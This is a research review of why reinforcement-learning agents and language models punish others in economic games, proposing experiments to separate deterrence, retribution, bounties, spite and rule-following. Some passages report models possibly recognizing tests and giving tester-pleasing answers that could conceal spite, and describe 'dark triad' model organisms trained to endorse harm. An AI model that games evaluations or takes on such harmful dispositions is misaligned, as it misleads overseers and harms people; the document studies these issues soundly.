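Part of this increase may be mechanical, since a false report can make a cooperator look like a free rider. But a punisher who cares about accuracy should discount a report no better than a coin toss, and these participants evidently didn't do so enough. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, found that people were more sensitive to evidence in a game where they punished on behalf of someone else. The quality of the evidence affected how likely they were to punish, but the size of the sanction and the harm done did not.

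Poor evidence can't explain why some people punish cooperators even when they can see exactly what everyone contributed.

### The bounty motive

The agents in the berry game have no reason to deter. Berries are plentiful, and a player that eats a pink one harms only itself, so L, the punisher's loss from a violation, is zero. Punishers even earn points from violations, which they would no longer get if everyone complied. If the seven other players are equally likely to catch a violator, each violation is worth an average of 15/7, or about 2 points, to each of them.

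Their punishment still seems to deter. Among the populations with one rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the next fifth (a correlation of −0.79). With two rules, the correlation was weaker (−0.39) and could be due to chance. Köster and colleagues caution that the agents all react to one another, so these correlations alone can't establish the cause.

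If punishment teaches the other agents to comply, the bounty hunters will gradually have fewer violations to punish and so earn fewer bounties. But an agent that held back to preserve its future bounties would mostly leave the current one to a rival, much as an agent that spares an apple in Harvest may leave it to a neighbor. The lost bounties would also have little effect on training, because training credits a shot with rewards that arrive later in the same game, while the other agents change their eating habits over many games.

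The reward doesn't include the target's loss either. The environment gives the 35 points because the target is marked, and would give them even if the hit did no damage. Macé and colleagues warn that an agent may come to value harm for its own sake if harming others reliably brings reward during training. That could have happened in the berry game, where every profitable shot took 35 points from another agent. But the agents see colored pixels, not one another's scores. They can see a mark disappear but not the accompanying loss, so the network is more likely to have learned to pursue marks than harm.

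The harmless beam proposed earlier can therefore distinguish an agent that punishes for a reward from a retributive one only if the agent being tested can tell that the target loses nothing. In the berry game, the harmless beam and the ordinary one would look identical to the agent, so the experimenter would first have to train agents that can see the others' scores.

Köster and colleagues say their reward could model either an external payment for punishing or an internal one, and acknowledge that they supplied it without showing how it would arise. The two imply different motives. An internal reward for making wrongdoers lose would amount to retribution, while an external payment gives the agent a reason to punish only while someone keeps paying. An experimenter who knew about the 20-point charge but not the 35-point bounty would see an agent giving up points to punish on the group's behalf,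 although the agent gains more points than it loses each time it punishes correctly.

### Preventing a violation or punishing it

An agent that punishes to earn a reward needs violations to happen, while one that punishes to deter wants to stop them. An experimenter could test for this difference by letting an agent choose between preventing a violation and punishing it afterwards.

Suppose another player is approaching a forbidden berry, and eating it would cost the agent L points. The agent can pay b points to remove the berry, or wait and punish the player after it eats. This is the last forbidden berry, and the players will not meet again, so a punishment can't prevent anything further. Let v be what the agent gains from punishing after subtracting its cost. If v is positive, the agent prefers to wait when

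v − L > −b, or equivalently v > L − b.

With L = 10 and b = 5, a bounty hunter that earns v = 15 gains 5 points by waiting and punishing but loses 5 by removing the berry, so it waits, even though the violation hurts it. A deterrer that loses 20 points when it punishes would lose 30 in total by waiting and punishing, 10 by doing nothing and 5 by removing the berry, so it removes the berry.

The experimenter can then raise L until the agent switches to prevention. The bounty hunter switches at L = 20, and subtracting b recovers its v of 15. A retributive agent with w = 0.8 and no bounty gains 28 − 20 = 8 from punishing a wrongdoer, so it switches at L = 13.

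Not every retributive agent would wait for a violation. An agent might gain from punishing wrongdoers and so welcome violations, or it might only dislike unpunished wrongs and so prefer that no wrong happened. To help identify agents that want violations, the test can also let an agent give up some reward to place a forbidden berry in another player's path. The berry should be harmless to eat, since a spiteful agent might place a poisonous one just to do damage.

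| Motive | Remove the berry, or punish? | Pay to place a harmless forbidden berry? |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Removes it | No |
| Retribution that gains from punishing wrongdoers | Waits and punishes if v > L − b | Yes, if the expected gain exceeds the price |
| Retribution that dislikes unpunished wrongs | Removes it | No |
| Unconditional spite | Punishes if the damage is worth enough, with or without a violation | No |
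| Envy | Punishes only a richer player, with or without a violation | No |
| Bounty | Waits and punishes if v > L − b | Yes, if the expected bounty exceeds the price |

The test distinguishes agents that punish to deter from both agents paid a bounty for punishing and retributive agents that gain by punishing, even when all three would punish the same violations and spare the same rule-followers. It still doesn't distinguish the bounty-paid agents from the retributive ones.

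A reinforcement learner may have difficulty discovering prevention, because the benefit is that something doesn't happen. Without a rule, the agents in the berry game never learned to avoid a berry that reduced their own later reward from each berry by three quarters. Similarly, a learner that would benefit from removing forbidden berries might never discover this, and punish instead. The experimenter should therefore first train the agent in a game without a beam and check that it learns to remove berries when violations make it lose points. If it does, but still waits for the violation once it has a beam, a failure to discover prevention is unlikely to be the reason.

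## Learners rewarded for punishing what their group punishes

In the berry game, Köster and colleagues rewarded agents for hitting marked agents, using a rule fixed in advance. But people often have to learn what counts as a violation by watching what others punish. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn this way. Each agent predicts from past punishments what its group would punish, and is rewarded for punishing accordingly. The reward doesn't depend on what the target loses or on whether it behaves better afterwards, so the agent should keep punishing players that can't change. This makes it a useful case for the indifference test.

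### Learning what the group punishes

The agents punish one another by firing a short-range beam, which the paper calls zapping. When an agent has another player in range, zapping that player counts as disapproval and leaving it alone counts as approval. All agents receive a record of every such decision in the group, including what the deciding agent saw just beforehand. Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates the probability of a zap in a given scene.

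The classifier then determines the agent's intrinsic reward for zapping:

- +α if it puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more
- −β if it puts the probability below 0.5

The agent gets neither when it does not punish. In the main runs β was twice α (0.4 and 0.2 in one game, 2 and 1 in the other). The agent's policy also receives the classifier's prediction as an input, so the agent has less need to guess than the bounty hunters in the berry game, which had to recognize the mark themselves.

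The threshold of 0.5 is easier to reach than it sounds. Zaps are much rarer than decisions not to zap, so Vinitsky and colleagues gave the two groups equal total weight in training. With that weighting, a perfectly trained classifier would output

f_zap(x) / [f_zap(x) + f_spare(x)]

where f_zap(x) is how common scene x is among zaps, and f_spare(x) is how common it is among decisions not to zap. The output reaches 0.5 as soon as agents zap in that scene more often than they do on average. Suppose agents zap at 2% of all opportunities, but at 3% when the other player is gray. The classifier then predicts disapproval of gray players, and every agent starts to earn α for zapping them. A slight tendency that arose by chance can become a rule in this way, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect.

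The classifier learns from the zaps without any information about the reasons for them. If a few agents zapped their neighbors to get at nearby berries, or out of spite, the others could learn to treat such zapping as the group's rule and earn a reward for following it. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that the earliest rules may be as simple as zapping anyone who might compete for a visible berry.

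The classifier's training stopped after 50 to 100 million steps, while the policies continued to learn. In runs where its training continued, the group's earnings rose early and then quickly fell. The classifier may have forgotten how the group treated behavior that no longer occurred, or random zaps at cooperators may have trained it to recommend punishing them. The equal weighting makes the second explanation plausible. Once violators have disappeared, most of the remaining zaps are random ones at compliers, but zaps still carry half the weight in training, so the classifier's output for compliers rises towards 0.5. Agents could then start zapping compliers for the reward, and fail the complier test without any taste for harm.

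### Two games with several ways to cooperate

In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents eat berries at 384 sites and can replant any site as red, green or blue. Each color grows faster the more of it there is. At every step, an empty site regrows its berry with a probability of 0.0000025 times the number of berries of that color. An even mix of colors therefore produces at most 0.12 new berries per step, while a field of one color produces up to 0.37. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 points for a green one, so they disagree about which color to plant. Each agent would also rather eat than plant.

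The other game is a version of Cleanup with two types of pollution. Apples grow faster when there is much more of one type than of the other, so the agents have to concentrate on cleaning the same type. If they clean both equally, no apples grow. Each apple is worth 1 point.

In both games, agents take on the color of whatever they last planted or cleaned. Eating can turn them gray, so a gray player is usually a free rider. In the berry game, Vinitsky and colleagues made eaters less likely to turn gray as the field became more uniform. Without this change, agents had learned to keep replanting berries just to avoid looking like free riders.

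A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second zap within 50 steps takes 10 points from the target and removes it from the game for 25 steps. The shooter loses only the time it takes to fire.

### Results

Vinitsky and colleagues ran the berry game 20 times and the cleaning game 10 times, and compared the new agents with ordinary learners without the classifier or its reward. Groups of the new agents earned more on average in both games. These earnings subtract the points that agents lost to zaps and exclude the intrinsic reward, so the improvement doesn't come from counting that reward.

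The groups improved by changing whom they zapped rather than by zapping less. The total number of zaps was about the same as for ordinary learners in the berry game, and higher in the cleaning game. In the berry game, free riders and agents planting the second most common color became more likely to be hit, relative to agents planting the dominant color. An agent could therefore avoid zaps by planting what most others planted. The punishment encouraged cooperation even though no agent's intrinsic reward depended on that effect.

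Some groups settled on blue berries, although every agent prefers either red or green. If all agents eat equally often, the group earns a third less from a blue field than from a red or green one. It still earns up to 2.25 times as much as it would from an even mix, so even this rule can leave the group better off than having no rule.

These groups also show why the complier test depends on knowing the group's rule. An agent that plants red berries in a blue group works as hard as the others, and half of the group would prefer a red field. But if the classifier predicts disapproval of red planters, the others earn a reward for zapping it. An experimenter who counted every planter as a complier would see agents zapping contributors and might conclude that the zappers were spiteful.

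### Zapping to win berries

As in the 2017 commons game, the agents also have a selfish reason to zap, because freezing a rival for 25 steps can leave more berries for the shooter. Envy, which can motivate fines in Harvest, has no role here because the reward doesn't compare agents' earnings.

The rewards in the berry game suggest that competition could be a stronger motive for zapping than agreeing with the group. A shooter gains 1 or 2 points if its zap wins it one extra berry and loses only 0.4 if the classifier predicts approval of the target, so it still comes out at least 0.6 ahead. In the main cleaning game, where β is 2, a shooter that zaps against the classifier's prediction has to win three extra apples to come out ahead. Vinitsky and colleagues also tried that game with α and β both at 0.9, so one extra apple was enough. The groups earned slightly less than with the original values,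 but still more than ordinary learners.

The deterrence value of a zap is much smaller than the 0.2 points for agreeing with the group. Suppose red berries occupy 300 of the 384 sites, and a zap leads its target to replant one more site as red. This adds at most about 0.0015 berries per step, and the shooter can expect to get a sixteenth of them. With the discount rate used in training, its share of all future extra berries is worth less than 0.02 points, even if it prefers red. The zap would have to lead to more than ten extra plantings to be worth 0.2 points.

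Ordinary learners could also win berries by zapping, which may explain why they zapped as often as the new agents in the berry game. A zap at a complier is therefore weak evidence of spite when there are berries nearby. An experimenter could place the players where neither can reach any berries and see whether the zapping continues. Agents that zap to win berries would have no reason to continue, while agents that zap to agree with the group would still earn α.

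### Punishing players that can't change

For the indifference test, an experimenter could place one of these agents among scripted free riders that eat berries and never plant any, however often the agent zaps them. Trained agents with frozen weights would make worse targets, because they can still react during a game, for example by running away after the first zap. Deterrence gives no reason to zap the scripted players, since Δ is 0. But the classifier would still predict disapproval of them, so the agent should keep zapping them to earn α. This prediction follows from the reward formula and is untested. Vinitsky and colleagues didn't run such a test, and all the agents' policies kept learning in their experiments.

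The result also depends on whether the agent under test can still learn.

Almost any agent that has learned to zap free riders may keep zapping them out of habit if the experimenter freezes its weights. Suppose an agent learned to zap gray players because this used to make them start planting. A scripted free rider looks the same on its screen as one that could reform, so the agent still fires. Continued zapping is therefore weak evidence about the agent's motive. Stopping after several failures would be more informative, because it would suggest that the agent tracks whether its punishment works, as the agent built by Tang and colleagues does.

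The experimenter can instead let the agent continue training among the scripted players. If each zap subtracts from the agent's reward and never improves anyone's behavior, training will gradually make zapping rarer, unless something other than deterrence rewards it.

| Why the agent zaps free riders | Frozen weights | Retraining with a cost per zap |
|---|---|---|
| Deterrence, as a fixed habit | Continues | Fades |
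| Deterrence, with attention to whether zaps work | Stops | Fades |
| Reward for agreeing with the group | Continues | Continues if α exceeds the cost |
| Reward for the target's loss | Continues | Continues if the reward exceeds the cost |
| Winning berries | Continues | Continues if the berries are worth more than the cost |
| A taste for harm that training produced by accident | Continues | Probably fades |

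The retraining version needs to deduct points for each zap. Otherwise an agent loses only a moment by firing, and training does little to remove useless zaps. Suppose the experimenter deducts 0.1 points per zap and keeps berries out of reach. An agent that earns 0.2 points for agreeing with the group still gains 0.1 each time. If the experimenter raises the deduction, zapping should stop being worthwhile at about 0.2, which gives the value of α.

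The classifier has to stay frozen during retraining. The scripted players never zap, so if the classifier kept learning, its only examples of zapping would be the agent's own. The agent would soon be earning a reward for matching its own past behavior.

An agent rewarded for agreement and an agent rewarded for harm would both keep zapping. To tell them apart, the experimenter could train a new classifier on records from a group that punishes different players, such as those who plant red, and then retrain the agent with that classifier. An agent rewarded for agreement should switch to the new targets, while one rewarded for harm would have no reason to stop zapping the old ones, because it gains from any player's loss.

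The last row of the table suggests a more basic limit, which is that retraining shows only which behavior the reward supports. If an agent acquired a taste for harm by accident, a penalty for each zap could train that taste away, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the agent had been trying to deter. The frozen version avoids this problem because it leaves the agent unchanged, but it can't rule out habit. Running the retraining version properly also requires access to the agent's original reward.

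### Ordinary learners that can pay to punish

Ordinary learners may give up punishment even when their targets can learn. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023) tested this with five agents that played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs, with ten rounds per game. After each round, depending on the version of the game, an agent could punish its partner (direct punishment), a player in another pair (third-party punishment), or either. The study tested each version with and without letting agents choose their partners by reputation. It ran each of the six combinations 20 times, with 2,000 games per run.

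Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target had defected, the punisher also received 7 or 12 points.

| Payment for punishing a defector | Punisher's net change if the target defected | Punisher's net change if the target cooperated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −3 | −10 | Agents did not learn to punish, and settled on defection |
| 12 | +2 | −10 | Agents learned to punish defectors, and mostly cooperated |

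With the lower reward, punishment failed in all six combinations. Reputation didn't help, although punishing a defector raised an agent's reputation by 2 and other agents could use reputations to choose their partners. The 3-point fine was large enough to work, since it led to cooperation when punishers received the higher reward, but with the lower reward agents had too little to gain from imposing it.

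This is only limited evidence that ordinary learners can't discover deterrence. In the direct-punishment version, agents chose their moves based on what they and their partner had done in the previous round, but they couldn't observe whether the partner had punished them. A fine could therefore change a partner's behavior only gradually, through training, and by then the punisher might have moved on to someone else. An agent that could respond to a fine in the next round would give its partner a better reason to learn to punish.

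The higher reward was inspired by the bounty in the berry game and works like it. The agents gain 2 points for each defector they punish, so they too should keep punishing scripted defectors that never change, even if training continues.

Early in training, the agents that could punish only their partners often punished cooperators. At the start, they chose at random in almost nine out of ten decisions. The punisher lost 10 points each time and the target lost 3, so treating these punishments as deliberate would imply a taste for damage w of at least 3.3. From around the 140th game, the agents rapidly learned to punish defectors instead. Cooperation spread after about 350 games, and punishment became rare as fewer defectors remained.

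Agents that could punish third parties continued to punish some cooperators until the end, while agents that punished only their partners learned to spare them. The study suggests that cooperation spread so quickly in the first groups that the agents had too few chances to learn from punishing defectors. Random choices alone can't explain the difference, because all agents made at least a fifth of their punishment decisions at random.

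Punishment faded with the lower reward even though the targets could learn. If it also fades when the agent is retrained among scripted targets, that wouldn't show that the agent had been punishing to deter. The experimenter should also retrain a copy of the agent among targets that can adapt, with the same loss of reward per punishment. Deterrence is a good explanation only if punishment survives among the targets that can adapt and fades among the scripted ones.

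## Language models that pay to punish in one-shot games

A language model has no known reward to check a test against, so almost all the evidence about why it punishes comes from its answers in written games. The most detailed study uses a fairness game in which the punisher has lost nothing.

### A third party judging a split

Two players jointly earn 30 points. One of them, the divider, keeps between 15 and 20 and gives the rest to the other, the receiver. A third player, who has 10 points, sees the split and can either accept it or give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9, to cut the divider's earnings to zero. The receiver keeps its share either way. Each of the six splits is paired with each of the ten amounts, which makes 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players.

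Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, put 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults and four language models in the third player's position. GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3 answer directly, while o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps first. The researchers ran each model 1,017 times, starting each run with a description of one participant, including age, gender and scores on five psychological questionnaires. They collected the models' answers in mid-2025, so newer models may behave differently.

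All four models punished more than people did. Where a person would punish half of the time, the estimates correspond to punishing about 92% of the time for o3-mini, 97% for GPT-3.5 and 98% for DeepSeek-R1.

People responded to both how unfair the split was and how much punishing cost. Their odds of punishing fell by 63% for each additional 1.7 points the receiver got, and by 55% for each additional 2.9 points punishing cost. The models mostly responded to whether the split was equal. Their punishment rose sharply between 15:15 and 16:14, then stayed about the same up to 20:10. Cost generally influenced them less than it influenced people, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing cost more.

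The jump in punishment at 16:14 is informative because the 15:15 rounds are a complier test, showing whether the agent also punishes fair dividers. An unconditionally spiteful agent would pay almost as much to destroy a fair divider's 15 points as a slightly unfair divider's 16, so it would not accept the first split and punish the second at nearly every price.

Envy doesn't explain the punishment well either. The divider is richer than the third player in every round, by 5 points after an equal split and by 6 after a 16:14 split. A third player with no guilt and the envy weight of 5 that Hughes and colleagues gave their learners would pay up to 3.6 points to punish the equal split and up to 4.3 to punish the 16:14 split. Even an unlimited envy weight would not justify paying 6 points or more at 16:14, yet Liu and colleagues report that models leaned towards punishment when its price was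 high and the inequality was minor.

A wish for equality between the two players is also a poor explanation. After a 16:14 split they are 2 points apart, and punishment widens the gap to 14 by leaving the divider with nothing and the receiver with 14. Even after a 20:10 split, the gap is 10 points both before and after punishment.

Retribution fits the jump better, and so does a rule such as "punish anyone who splits unequally".

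### A flat response to cost

An agent that values the target's loss will pay up to w × d to punish, where w is its taste for damage and d is the damage done. Punishing a player who kept 16 points removes all 16, so an agent with a w of 0.57 punishes at every price up to 9 points. Its response to cost looks flat only because the experiment never sets a price high enough to stop it. A flat response therefore gives a lower limit on w, but only if the agent treats its own points as worth keeping.

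If the points have no value to the model, c is zero whatever number appears in the prompt. Liu and colleagues suggest that the lack of real stakes may explain the models' rigid punishment. But their human participants had little at stake either. A point was worth 0.01 yuan, so the highest price was about one US cent. People still punished less as the price rose, so low stakes alone are not enough to make punishment insensitive to price.

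The model may also follow a rule that does not depend on the price. Liu and colleagues favor this explanation, and compare it to a known bias towards giving the "correct answer". GPT-3.5 punished more when the price was higher, which no motive considered here predicts. This supports the idea that a model need not treat a stated price as a loss. GPT-3.5 may have treated a high price as a sign of a serious offense or an admirable sacrifice, though this is speculation.

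Varying the damage would help separate a rule from a taste for harm. Suppose the price stays at 9 points and the fine removes either 16 points or 1. An agent with a w of 0.6 pays for the larger fine, which is worth 9.6 points to it, and refuses the smaller one, which is worth 0.6. An agent that follows a rule about unequal splits pays for both. The experimenter could also give the third player 40 points and charge 30 to remove 16, which would be worthwhile only for an agent with a w above 1.875.

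The original game can't test for excess because its only punishment removes everything. A divider who takes one point too many loses 16, but the punisher did not choose that amount. Letting the punisher set the fine would show whether it stops at the enforcement minimum.

### Reported emotions

Before each choice, people and models rated how positive or negative they felt and how strongly. Among unequal splits at the same price, more negative ratings were associated with more punishment. The correlation was −0.19 for people, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1 and −0.73 for o3-mini. People and every model except GPT-3.5 reported a more positive change in feeling after punishing than after accepting.

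Liu and colleagues also trained a statistical model for each group to predict that group's choices from the split, the price and the emotion ratings. They then estimated how much emotion and price contributed to the predictions, using positive numbers for a factor that promoted punishment and negative numbers for one that held it back.

| Group | Emotion | Price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.189 | −0.286 |
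| o3-mini | 0.567 | −0.229 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.556 | −0.182 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.444 | −0.091 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.079 | 0.142 |

Both reasoning models responded to the price more than DeepSeek-V3 did, but less than people. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference. Each factor's contribution is a share of the total influence on a choice, so a factor that predicts a model's choices very well leaves a smaller share for price. A model also writes its emotion rating just before its choice and may base both on the same judgment of the split, in which case the rating predicts the choice without causing it.

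A second experiment addressed causation by leaving out the questions about emotion. Asking them nearly doubled the odds that people punished. The effect was about as large for o3-mini and larger for the other models, with the odds for DeepSeek-R1 rising more than fivefold. People who solved a math problem on the same type of grid did not punish more, so the increase among people came from the questions about feelings rather than from the extra task.

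Liu and colleagues conclude that the models' choices may arise from an intermediate emotional state, and that the experiment rules out the possibility that the models are only reproducing a pattern from their training text. The second conclusion is too strong. In human writing, a witness who describes feeling angry about an injustice is more likely to punish it. A model that has learned this association would punish more after being asked about its feelings, whether or not it has anything like an emotional state.

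The mood ratings don't identify a motive anyway. An agent may report a better mood after punishing because the divider lost money, because the agent upheld a rule, or because it expects people to feel better after punishing. In the trust game, people's own statements did not predict retributive punishment either.

### Punishing as a victim and as a bystander

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, varied who had suffered the loss across their two main punishment games. In both, a model could pay 6 points to remove 30 from the offender, which requires a w of at least 0.2. In the victim's game, the model had given its partner 50 points, which the experimenters doubled, and the partner had given nothing back. In the bystander's game, one participant had taken from another, gaining 30 points while the victim lost 50. The fine in that game equalled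 the offender's gain, which makes it the enforcement minimum if punishment is certain.

The table gives the number of trials out of 100 in which each model punished.

| Model | Type | As victim | As bystander |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Non-reasoning | 13 | 98 |
| o1 | Reasoning | 4 | 59 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Non-reasoning | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash-Thinking | Reasoning | 74 | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Non-reasoning | 90 | 95 |
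| DeepSeek-R1 | Reasoning | 79 | 100 |

In the OpenAI and Google pairs, the reasoning model punished less in both games. Because the reasoning models also cooperated less, Li and Shirado think they were withdrawing from costly efforts that benefit others. But in the DeepSeek pair, the reasoning model punished more as a bystander, and so did Claude-3.7-Sonnet with its reasoning mode on. So reasoning before answering doesn't reliably stop a model from paying for punishment that brings it nothing.

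GPT-4o's results are hard to explain by envy. As a victim, it had 50 points and its partner had 200. As a bystander, it had 100 and the offender had 130. Under the formula that Hughes and colleagues used, again without guilt, punishing increases a victim's utility if its envy weight is above 0.25, but a bystander's only if the weight is above 0.5. Any envious agent that punishes as a bystander should therefore also punish as a victim, yet GPT-4o punished as a victim in only 13 of 100 trials. It may have treated taking from someone as wrong and failing to give as permissible. The type of offense and GPT-4o's role changed together, so the study can't separate their effects.

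The same models played a game in which they could give any part of 100 points to a partner who had none. On average, each model gave between 28 and 50 points. An unconditionally spiteful agent would have given nothing, so this result is much more direct evidence against unconditional spite than the results of the punishment games.

DeepSeek-R1 also never cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma or in a game about contributing to a common pot. Cooperating would have lowered its score by 100 points in the first game and by a net 50 in the second. This suggests that points influenced R1's choices, but R1 may instead have given the answers it learned as standard, which are to defect in a dilemma and to punish a thief.

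Deterrence could also explain the punishment, because Li and Shirado told the models that future interaction was uncertain. A victim loses 100 points when its partner gives nothing. If the model assumed a one-in-five chance of meeting the partner again and expected a fine to lower the chance of another refusal by 30 percentage points, the fine would save it an expected 0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6 points, exactly the number it spends to impose the fine.

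### Stated beliefs, desires and intentions

A third study, *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used almost the same game as Liu and colleagues, with dollars instead of points, and asked models to explain their choices. It compared 54 people with five models, each of which played 104 invented characters. DeepSeek-V3 punished unequal splits almost regardless of the price of punishing, and the GPT models switched from accepting to punishing once a split was unequal. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B rarely punished.

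The prompt may have encouraged these switches. Zhou and colleagues called the third player "the judge" and wrote that an equal split might indicate fairness while other splits were "not absolutely fair". A model could act on the experimenters' description of the offense without applying any standard of its own.

For a few cases, Zhou and colleagues recorded a model's stated belief, desire and intention. In one case, GPT-4o paid $5 to punish an $18:$12 split and explained that holding the divider accountable "encourages a more equitable distribution in future rounds". The stated reason is deterrence, but every round had new players, so the model would not meet this divider again. The prompt numbered the rounds, which may have suggested a continuing game.

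DeepSeek-V3's stated aim was to restore fairness, or in one answer to "correct this imbalance". But the punishment widened the gap between the two players' earnings from $6 to $12. This known effect doesn't match the stated aim, although "imbalance" might refer to a moral imbalance, which punishment could correct without making earnings more equal.

DeepSeek-V3 also punished when playing two very different characters, one highly altruistic and the other with little concern for others. Its explanations varied with each character's traits. For the second character, it attributed the punishment partly to high neuroticism and listed the character's questionnaire scores.

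GPT-3.5 described the same offense differently depending on its decision. With a $20:$10 split, it punished when punishing cost $0 or $5 and accepted when it cost $2 or $10. When it punished for free, it called the split unfair and self-serving, but when it accepted at $2, it wrote that the split was "not dramatically off". These are single answers from a model with some randomness in its output, and Zhou and colleagues don't report how often such reversals occurred. They still show that we can't determine a model's motive from its stated reason without testing whether its choice changes when that reason no longer applies.

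### "One-shot" and "unobserved" as sentences in a prompt

Human participants can see that they are playing with strangers and know that they will go home afterwards. A language model can tell that a game is one-shot only from a sentence in the prompt. Punishment in such a game is evidence against deterrence as the motive only if that sentence affects the model's choice.

In an early study, *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models*, Chan, Riché and Clifton (2023) built a collection of stories in which someone has broken an agreement or caused unjustified harm, and the punisher can choose a lenient, proportionate or harsh punishment. The larger GPT-3 models trained to follow instructions chose proportionate punishments more often. The models' choices did not differ significantly between encounters described as one-shot, as infinitely repeated and without any time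 horizon.

When Chan and colleagues told the largest of these models to act as a game theorist, it cooperated much less in the Prisoner's Dilemma. It evidently had some understanding of the game's strategy that it did not use by default. These models are now several generations old, so the result is mainly a reason to test newer ones.

The stories were also an early attempt at an excess test, but an imperfect one, because a punishment in proportion to the harm can be above or below the enforcement minimum, which depends on the offender's gain. Quality was another problem. A GPT-3 model wrote many of the stories, and when the researchers rechecked 20 punishment stories, the paid reviewers had made mistakes on 30%. Half of the mistakes were about whether a punishment was really lenient.

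It is harder to make a model believe that its choice is unobserved. An experimenter can promise that the other players won't see the choice, but someone will read or score the answer. People care about this kind of audience. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017), a review, describes experiments in which people entrusted more money to those who had punished selfishness on someone else's behalf. A model trained to give answers that human raters liked could punish unfairness because doing so makes a good impression. Telling a model that it is unobserved can still change its behavior. In the simulation described earlier, language-model agents punished less often when no other player could see them.

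The use of points is another weakness, and experimenters could replace them with something the model is known to avoid. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 language models choose between tasks and then carry out the tasks they chose. The models tended to avoid tedious ones. A punishment experiment could therefore require a model to alphabetize a list before it can fine anyone, and use longer lists to make punishing more tedious. The experimenter would first have to check that the model avoids longer lists when nothing else is at stake.

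Models may react to the target's loss even though it is also fictional. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared work that models produced for an ordinary competition with work for which the prompt described a harmful consequence that nobody would actually suffer. Judges preferred the second kind in only 40.5% of comparisons, compared with the 50% expected if the described harm had no effect.

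### Imitation and test recognition

The games closely follow famous experiments. Liu and colleagues adapted theirs from a study by Fehr and Fischbacher, and Li and Shirado based theirs on a set of games used with human participants. A large language model's training text very likely includes discussions of such experiments and their usual result, that people pay to punish unfairness, so a model could repeat this result without any motive concerning the players.

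Simple copying of human behavior would not explain the models' sharp switch, because people punished gradually more as splits became more unequal and gradually less as the price rose. The switch looks more like the one-line summary of the research than its results.

A model that recognizes a test may also choose the answer it predicts the tester will approve of. This could mislead researchers, because a model that chooses answers that appear fair would punish unfair dividers and spare fair ones, as a retributive agent does. The same behavior could also conceal spite. Li and Shirado made recognition easy by telling the model at the start of every session that it was participating in a study.

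One check is to keep the payoffs and change the story. For example, several software agents might share a computing budget. If one took more than its share, the model could give up part of its own allocation to cut the offender's. If the model punishes in the laboratory game but not in the computing-budget version, recognition or imitation probably contributed to the original result. Renaming the punishment is a weaker check because it leaves the rest of a familiar experiment in place. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) tried four names for the same sanction in a repeated game and found that the wording did not account for its results.

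Asking the model afterwards whether it suspected a test is less reliable, because the question itself suggests the answer.

### Hidden punishment as a prompt

Crockett and colleagues separated people's motives for punishing by varying whether the target learned of the fine and whether a person or a computer had caused the unfair outcome. None of the three fairness-game studies above varied either condition, although both variations would be easy to add.

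The fine would have to change first, because a punishment that removes all of the divider's points can't be hidden. A divider who expects 20 points and receives none can guess what happened. In a workable version, the third player could spend up to 5 points, removing 2 of the divider's points for each one spent, and the divider would also receive a random bonus of unknown size. The experimenter could then combine one sentence from each pair below.

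| Condition | Sentence in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Open | "Player 1 will learn their final total and how many points you removed." |
| Hidden | "Player 1 will learn their final total but not that anyone could remove points." |
| Person | "Player 1 chose this split." |
| Computer | "A computer chose this split at random, and Player 1 could not change it." |

The model won't meet the divider again, so deterrence here means punishing to make the divider treat other people better later. After a 20:10 split, the motives would lead to the following choices.

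| Explanation | Open, person | Hidden, person | Open, computer | Hidden, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterrence | Punishes | Spares | Spares | Spares |
| Retribution | Punishes | Punishes | Spares | Spares |
| Unconditional spite or envy | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| A rule against unequal splits | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes | Punishes |
| A rule against choosing unequal splits | Punishes | Punishes | Spares | Spares |

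The experiment would still not distinguish retribution from a learned rule against unfair choices, so it should also vary how much damage each point does.

Telling the model in some of the open games that Player 1 will never divide anything again could separate deterrence from the wish to be understood. A model that punishes to deter should then stop punishing, while one that punishes so that Player 1 knows about it should continue.

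The sentences need testing in several wordings, because a phrase such as "will not learn" could affect the choice by suggesting secrecy or wrongdoing. A question about feelings was enough to raise DeepSeek-R1's odds of punishing more than fivefold. To check that the model understands the conditions without influencing its choice, the experimenter can give a separate copy the same prompt, followed by a quiz like the one in the trust game.

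### Testing the test on antisocial models

If a language model spares compliers and refuses to pay for hidden fines, it may have no taste for harm, or the test may be unable to detect one. Running the test on a model known to seek harm would help show which is true. Researchers call a model they have deliberately given a harmful trait a *model organism*.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) produced some candidates in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*. The dark triad consists of three personality traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers trained seven language models to give the most extreme answers to questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits. The Machiavellian training set had only 36 items. They also trained "light" versions on the opposite answers, for a total of 56 models.

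The effects extended beyond the questionnaires. The researchers gave the models dilemmas in which a harmful act is wrong both by its consequences and by ordinary moral rules. The original models endorsed the harm in 22.3% of cases, compared with 44.3% for the versions trained on all three traits and 54.0% for the Machiavellian versions. The models also differed on a scale of inappropriate reactions, such as joy at other people's pain, where lower scores mean more such reactions. The Machiavellian versions averaged 2.39 and the original models 4.64.

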